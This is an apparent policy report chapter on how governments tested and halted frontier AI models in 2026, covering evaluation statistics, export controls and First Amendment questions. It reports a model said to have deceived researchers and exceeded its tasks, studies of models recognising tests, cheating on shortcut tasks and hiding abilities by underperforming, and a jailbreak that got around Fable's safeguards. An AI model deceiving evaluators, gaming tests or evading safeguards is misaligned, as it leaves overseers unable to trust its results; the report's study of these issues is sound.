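The UK AI Security Institute has published broad trends in what models can do. According to the UK government, the leading models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, when one model also completed a task that normally requires an expert with up to ten years' experience. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These figures can help a government plan its defences, but the public can't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe to release. An early count by Raconteur, a British business magazine, found only two detailed evaluations from the institute, which had tested 22 models without naming them.

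Testers often work quickly. The British and American institutes published their first joint test of a model before release in 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. In April 2026 the British institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing.

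The American testers at CAISI have also examined Chinese models, for which they needed no permission because anyone can download the weights. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI committed in advance to a set of benchmarks. The model looked roughly level with the leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but lagged behind them on CAISI's. In July, CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Such comparisons help officials estimate how much time they would gain by delaying an American model, but they come too late to affect the Chinese model's release.

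Anthropic reports that government testers found several weaknesses in the filters on its Claude models, before and after deployment, and that it repaired them. This is probably the most practical benefit of the voluntary agreements, since the company learned of the weaknesses from people who wanted them fixed.

In the clearest recent case of a test stopping a release, the testers worked for the developer. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The case shows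 that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch because of bad test results, but outsiders cannot tell how often companies get similar results and release the model anyway.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 test conversations, the testers can be 95% confident only that it does so less than about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar requests would give about 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, but an attacker will look for whatever the testers missed.

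A model may also recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included two UK AISI researchers, showed 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. In each company's closed-source family, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

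If models behave differently when they are being tested, the results could understate or overstate the danger. A model might seem safer than it is because it behaves well when watched, or because it hides an ability by deliberately doing badly. It might also seem more dangerous than it is because it takes more risks in a simulation, where nothing has consequences.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The study still found that such mentions had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one case, the model suspected a test, reasoned that refusing might be the correct response and went ahead anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized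 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a possible test had at most small effects on the answers.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

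The newest models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's models cheated on a task with an obvious shortcut. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a reviewer could not assume that a method that worked on last month's model still works on its successor.

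Testers can make a model less likely to suspect a test by imitating ordinary use more closely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test at most 2.6 times as often in simulated use as in real use. The gap was much larger for traditional tests. Simulation works best for everyday behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks officials care about arise only in high-stakes tasks for which people probably don't yet use models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details are.

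*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment. A reviewer could then certify that the model refused certain requests under certain conditions, which is a much narrower claim than saying it is safe.

### Nuclear knowledge and the state

Some tests need knowledge that only a government has. A company's staff can see that a model has described a nuclear weapon, but they cannot safely check whether the description is right. They don't know exactly what is secret, and under the born-secret rule a correct answer key would itself be Restricted Data.

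Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the agency's staff had tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, then given the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was written at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

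The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

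The three percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons queries. If the total was around 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have had about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. In real traffic, almost every conversation is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

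When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. A second stage, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught weapons prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

The arrangement let the company use some of the government's knowledge without seeing the secrets behind it, but gave the government no power over releases. It also has a drawback seen in the *Progressive* case, because any list of warning signs gives readers hints about what officials consider sensitive. Another drawback is that the classifier protects only hosted models.

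### How often a flagged model is dangerous

The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer deciding whether to block a model. Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models, so only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, are dangerous.

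An official who blocked every flagged model would stop nearly three safe ones for each dangerous one. That could still be the right policy if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, as it surely would if the danger were a pandemic. For a smaller danger, the official would do better to hold the flagged models briefly and test them again:

| Rule, applied to 1,000 models | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released | Share of blocked models that are dangerous |
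|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block after one flag | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Block after two flags, if the tests' errors are independent | About 16 | 2 or 3 | About 4 | 87% |
| Block after two flags, if the second test repeats half the false alarms | About 16 | 24 or 25 | About 4 | 40% |

A second test helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's, as with a vote among laboratories. Independence is more likely if a hands-on trial follows a written exam. The second test also lets through about two additional dangerous models, so an official might respond to a split result by requiring stronger safeguards or a limited release.

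All these figures depend on the assumed 2%. If 20% of models were dangerous, about 82% of the models that the same single test flagged would be dangerous, so a flag should count for more as models become more capable. But nobody knows the true share of dangerous models. Developers also release too few frontier models each year for officials to measure a test's error rates precisely, and if officials block a model, they may never find out whether it was dangerous.

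## April–July 2026: The US government halts and clears AI releases

In June 2026 the US government halted two Anthropic models three days after the company released them. Two weeks later, officials were approving the first customers for a new OpenAI model. Both interventions stemmed from alarm over an earlier model that Anthropic had decided not to release widely.

### Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview

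On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. The partners were supposed to find and repair flaws before attackers got a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

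A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside evidence matters. The independent research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of cyber skill into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

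Most of those tests measure exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had improved it. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

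If rivals kept to the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about seven months, so the restriction could give defenders roughly that long. The time was much more useful to defenders than it had been with GPT-2, because they could repair the flaws Mythos Preview found.

### A draft order with a 90-day review

Mythos Preview changed minds in an administration that had taken office promising to free AI from regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the first to worry, largely because attacks using such models could threaten the financial system, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that some officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them.

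The resulting draft order invited developers to give the government up to 90 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had read the draft said that government testers used to depend on the companies to explain what a model would do, but now felt ready to examine models without that help.

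President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the draft's other reported opponents and OpenAI among its supporters. Some critics also worried that the 90-day window would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests.

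Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but acknowledged its drawbacks. A company that took part would release its model later than one that did not, and the reviewers might struggle to keep up, since the industry had recently released six models in three months. But they worried more about having no procedure at all. Without one, they predicted that the White House would improvise under pressure in the first real emergency, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

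### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. Its main change was to cut the review from 90 days to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for cyber ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST is only consulted, although its centre CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading companies.

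A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer cannot easily work this out alone, because the tests are secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", who may get the model well before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

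The order sets no date for public release and gives officials no new power to delay a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft contained the same sentence. The White House stressed the point in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026): "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

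But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. Under section 5, agencies keep all their powers under other laws, including export law. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for a model ten days later without breaking the order's terms, though hardly in keeping with its spirit.

The Congressional Research Service also pointed to weaknesses in the voluntary scheme. Developers may decline to take part, the secret threshold may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. Government systems that hold sensitive details about models would give hackers a new target.

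### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It is unclear what that approval involved, because the tests required by the new order did not exist yet.

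Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they referred him to Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but offered no evidence for it and did not explain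 why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies at once, whereas the department normally extends export controls by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It had used such letters mainly to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on the risk from a few countries' intelligence services. Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers people who only use a model over the internet.

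For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban therefore covered customers abroad, many foreign students and workers in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting those employees might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

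The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". By the company's account, the letter came a little over four hours after the call.

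The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter did not require their approval. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler denied acting on a phone call and said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. It is unclear from his answer whether anyone at CAISI had examined the Amazon finding before Lutnick signed.

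### Two accounts of the weakness

According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and that Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, felt they had "proof".

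Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration the company had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every company's safeguards have such narrow weaknesses, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats Fable's safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks.

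Officials said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and would not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts can be true if Amodei was willing to fix the model but unwilling to withdraw it first over a threat nobody had explained to him.

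The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also disclosed that Fable had demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement had left out, but said that every model it tried could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, cutting off foreign users denied them little, since American export controls do not stop a Chinese company from offering its own model. Epoch AI's findings are consistent with Anthropic's results, because Mythos's clear lead was in building attacks and the jailbreak mostly involved finding flaws.

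However, Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its evidence. The NSA may have known of something worse. Officials may also have feared what the jailbreak might lead to more than what it had already produced, which would have been reasonable on the first day.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked what evidence and criteria he had used, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed.

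Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress", and he dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the ban on Fable in place. This order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

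On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day after almost three weeks offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable, an older model answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product less useful. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

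According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained publicly that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He did not name any test that the model had failed in June and passed by July.

Anthropic made several commitments, including earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given the two sides a specific measure to debate on 12 June,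 but a government would be unwise to let the companies it oversees set the scale alone.

An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued to overturn the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in stages

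By late June OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to approve each customer. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. In practice, OpenAI proposed companies and officials responded.

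OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems, but accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

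OpenAI's tests showed no obvious reason for the restriction. The strongest version, Sol, found flaws in two web browsers and produced some components of an attack, but not a complete working attack by itself. That put it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot cover every way people might use a model. The government published no assessment of its own.

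Late on 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the government's clearance on 8 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

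The joint choice of partners resembled the procedure in the June order. But the order gives officials no say over when a model is released publicly, and OpenAI waited for their approval anyway. It had good reason to wait, since the government had shut down its rival's models two weeks before the preview began. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls had become an implicit threat to every developer, and Kessler's answer strongly supports that claim.

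### A fast halt without a published standard

The best argument for Lutnick's letter is that a rule with public comment takes months, while attackers could use a jailbreak within hours if it really did give them a powerful new tool. A halt to a hosted model is also easy to reverse, and Anthropic restored Fable in a day once officials agreed. Even the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Amodei himself had written that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks.

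The argument is strongest for a short halt. Suppose losing the models costs their users $20 million a day and a major cyberattack would cost $10 billion. A three-day halt would cost $60 million, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of such an attack by more than 0.6 percentage points. A 19-day halt would have to cut it by more than 3.8 points. If attackers can get the same help from another model, the reduction is close to zero however long the halt lasts. Officials could not have been sure of that on 12 June, so they had a reason to halt the models and check. Once several other models had reproduced the results, officials needed a different reason to continue the halt.

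The halt also hurt defenders. Selected organisations were using Mythos 5 to secure their software, and nobody had publicly accused them of misusing it, but they lost access for two weeks because of a problem with Fable. Foreign businesses learned that an American model they relied on could become unavailable within an afternoon, as the law firm HSF Kramer warned its clients.

A more fundamental objection is that Lutnick had no published standard. Anthropic admits that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. If every model fails a test, officials can decide which companies to punish for failing it. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to similar discretion in the licensing of encryption code. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan,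 2026), Wharton business school researcher Jonathan Iwry called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", and other critics pointed out that a rejected company has no way to appeal.

The lack of a standard looked worse because the controls applied to Anthropic, which was still in court with the Pentagon when Lutnick wrote. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the new controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

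Some evidence suggests that the government was not simply retaliating against Anthropic. Bessent, who pressed hardest for Fable's withdrawal, had earlier helped bring Anthropic back into talks with the White House. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also restricted a model from OpenAI, which was on good terms with the administration. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, but the timing of Amazon's discovery could explain that difference as easily as a grudge could. Outsiders could have compared the two cases if there had been a published standard. The agencies finished their voluntary framework in August and kept it secret.

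Lutnick did not wait for a rule or for other departments because he needed to act quickly. But urgency does not explain why, by Anthropic's account, officials described the evidence to the company only verbally, since sending the technical report would have taken minutes. Anthropic was the organisation best placed to check the finding and repair the model. The restriction also did not have to last "until further notice", even in an emergency. Lutnick could have set an end date and made his department justify any extension.

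## 2025–2026: Whether the law allows limits on AI models and AI research

Howard Lutnick relied on an export law when he ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If using a hosted model counts as an export, the Commerce Department can already decide which foreigners may use any American model, without proving to a judge that a particular user would do harm. Otherwise, the government needs a new law or the developer's agreement. In either case, a limit on a model may also have to satisfy the First Amendment, and a limit on a research paper certainly would.

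### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter applied to sending the models out of the United States and to their "release" to foreign nationals inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use probably involves neither. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The weights stay on the servers, and the user never sees them, the source code or the model's design.

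The Commerce Department's rules support this reading. The department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal controlled technology, so briefly seeing an item, or having "potential access" to it, is not necessarily a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. On that view, a foreign company can rent time on an American computer without anyone exporting the computer.

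The government's best reply is that access to a model can give away part of what it can do, through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories copy abilities from its models this way. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

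The analogy covers only part of the June order, because sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the question is whether anything controlled left the country. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, so it could much more easily justify limits on unusually heavy users than a ban on every foreigner.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might use the exemption for published software. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because a model that users never receive has not been published. But if the government argues that using a model amounts to receiving it, a model open to any paying customer begins to look like published software, which would help Anthropic claim the exemption.

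Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, distinguished three things the government might want to control. The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The model's individual answers might also count as technology, since the rules define it as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items arguably include equipment and software for cyberattacks. The case for controlling access to the running model is weakest, because export controls have not traditionally applied to software that people use over the internet.

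The theory about answers is the most promising for the government, but it does not fit Lutnick's order. His letter named two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers nobody has generated yet are only potential access. That point is weaker, because every export licence concerns a transfer that has not happened yet. The order's breadth is the main problem. A licence rule for working attack code might be lawful, but foreign customers also used Fable for ordinary work. Rozenshtein concluded that a total ban would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous answers. The company and the officials disagreed about whether the filters could do so.

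Other legal bases have their own gaps:

- Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An interim control still needs an export to control.
- The department's ordinary control list was no help, because the entry for model weights belonged to the framework that the Trump administration had abandoned in May 2025.
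- A separate rule restricts American services that support military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, whether or not anyone exports anything. It could cover a Chinese spy agency's account but not a Canadian law firm's.
- The Treasury's sanctions on Russia do cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which has an exception for "informational materials".

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote access to items that export law covers. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the department lacks this power now. Judges are usually cautious about such inferences, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to confirm an existing power.

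In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions. The announcement concerns hardware, so it does not settle the dispute about models.

### Legion's lawsuit

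Legion LegalTech, a company whose legal software depended on Fable 5, sued the government in a Washington federal court on 23 June 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel Lutnick's order and planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute and that the sanctions law's exception for informational materials protected the model.

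Legion had few other arguments. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so Legion had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that he had acted on thin evidence would probably not have been enough. The government could also have replied that its order never required Anthropic to cut off American users.

No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted by Spencer Fane, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

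Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that is already over, if it ended too quickly for them to rule in time and is likely to affect the same party again. They have done this with orders that stopped newspapers from reporting on a trial. Legion would have had to show that the government was likely to restrict it again. As in the *Progressive* case, the government lifted the restriction before the courts could settle the law, and it never gave up the power it had claimed.

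### Algorithms, weights and answers as speech

Even if Congress gave the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, the First Amendment might limit how the department used it. Whether it does may depend on which part of an AI system the department regulates.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They observe that courts since *Bernstein* have looked at how functional software is. Researchers write training algorithms in source code, which the judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated as expression because colleagues can read, criticise and improve it. By contrast, a computer adjusts weights automatically, and even specialists cannot fully interpret them.

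EFF argues that limits on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption. Its case depends less on who wrote the numbers than on what people do with the software, since free expression requires access to tools. It accepts that real cyber risks might justify limited rules, but it considers export controls especially easy to abuse when officials impose them without clear standards. (It mistakenly calls Lutnick's letter an executive order.)

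The precedents provide less support for First Amendment protection of model weights than EFF suggests. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion took no position on object code, the closest thing to weights in that dispute, and *Junger* dealt with source code.

The Second Circuit's 2001 ruling on DVD software may be a better guide, because it depended on who was communicating with whom. The Third Circuit summarised that ruling in the gun-file case: a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, code that passes between programmers is speech, and code supplied to an ordinary user may or may not be. Between programmers, object code is speech just as source code is. On this approach, posting weights so that other researchers can study how a model works might be speech, even if selling the same file to a company that only wants to run it is not. The Third Circuit's own test would probably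 distinguish these cases in a similar way, but the developer would first have to prove the expressive use.

The Supreme Court could soon clarify when the First Amendment covers code. Blackman and Flores want it to hold that the Amendment covers code that communicates something, without further proof. They report that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to their petition, but the Court requested a response on 24 September, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). Such a request usually means that at least one justice is interested.

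A model's answers are mostly ordinary text, so they look much more like speech than weights do. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects what people use a model to create, but does not give the model rights. A novelist who drafts with an AI model is still the speaker. It is less clear who is speaking when a user asks a question and reads the reply. The developer decided in training what kinds of answers to encourage, but has never seen that particular reply. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an algorithm can carry out its owners' expressive choices, but she questioned whether that would still be true if the owners left those choices to an AI model.

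In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who received the mail, not those of the foreign publishers. By the same reasoning, Americans may have a right to read a model's answers even if no human wrote them.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida issued an early ruling in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

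The right to receive answers is of little use to foreigners abroad, whom the First Amendment generally does not protect, so an order confined to them would raise fewer constitutional problems. But Lutnick's order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and in practice it ended access for Americans too. Even for people the First Amendment protects, the right does not cover every answer. Working attack code looks more like a tool than an idea, and a court could uphold a narrow restriction on it.

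### Three designs for controlling a release

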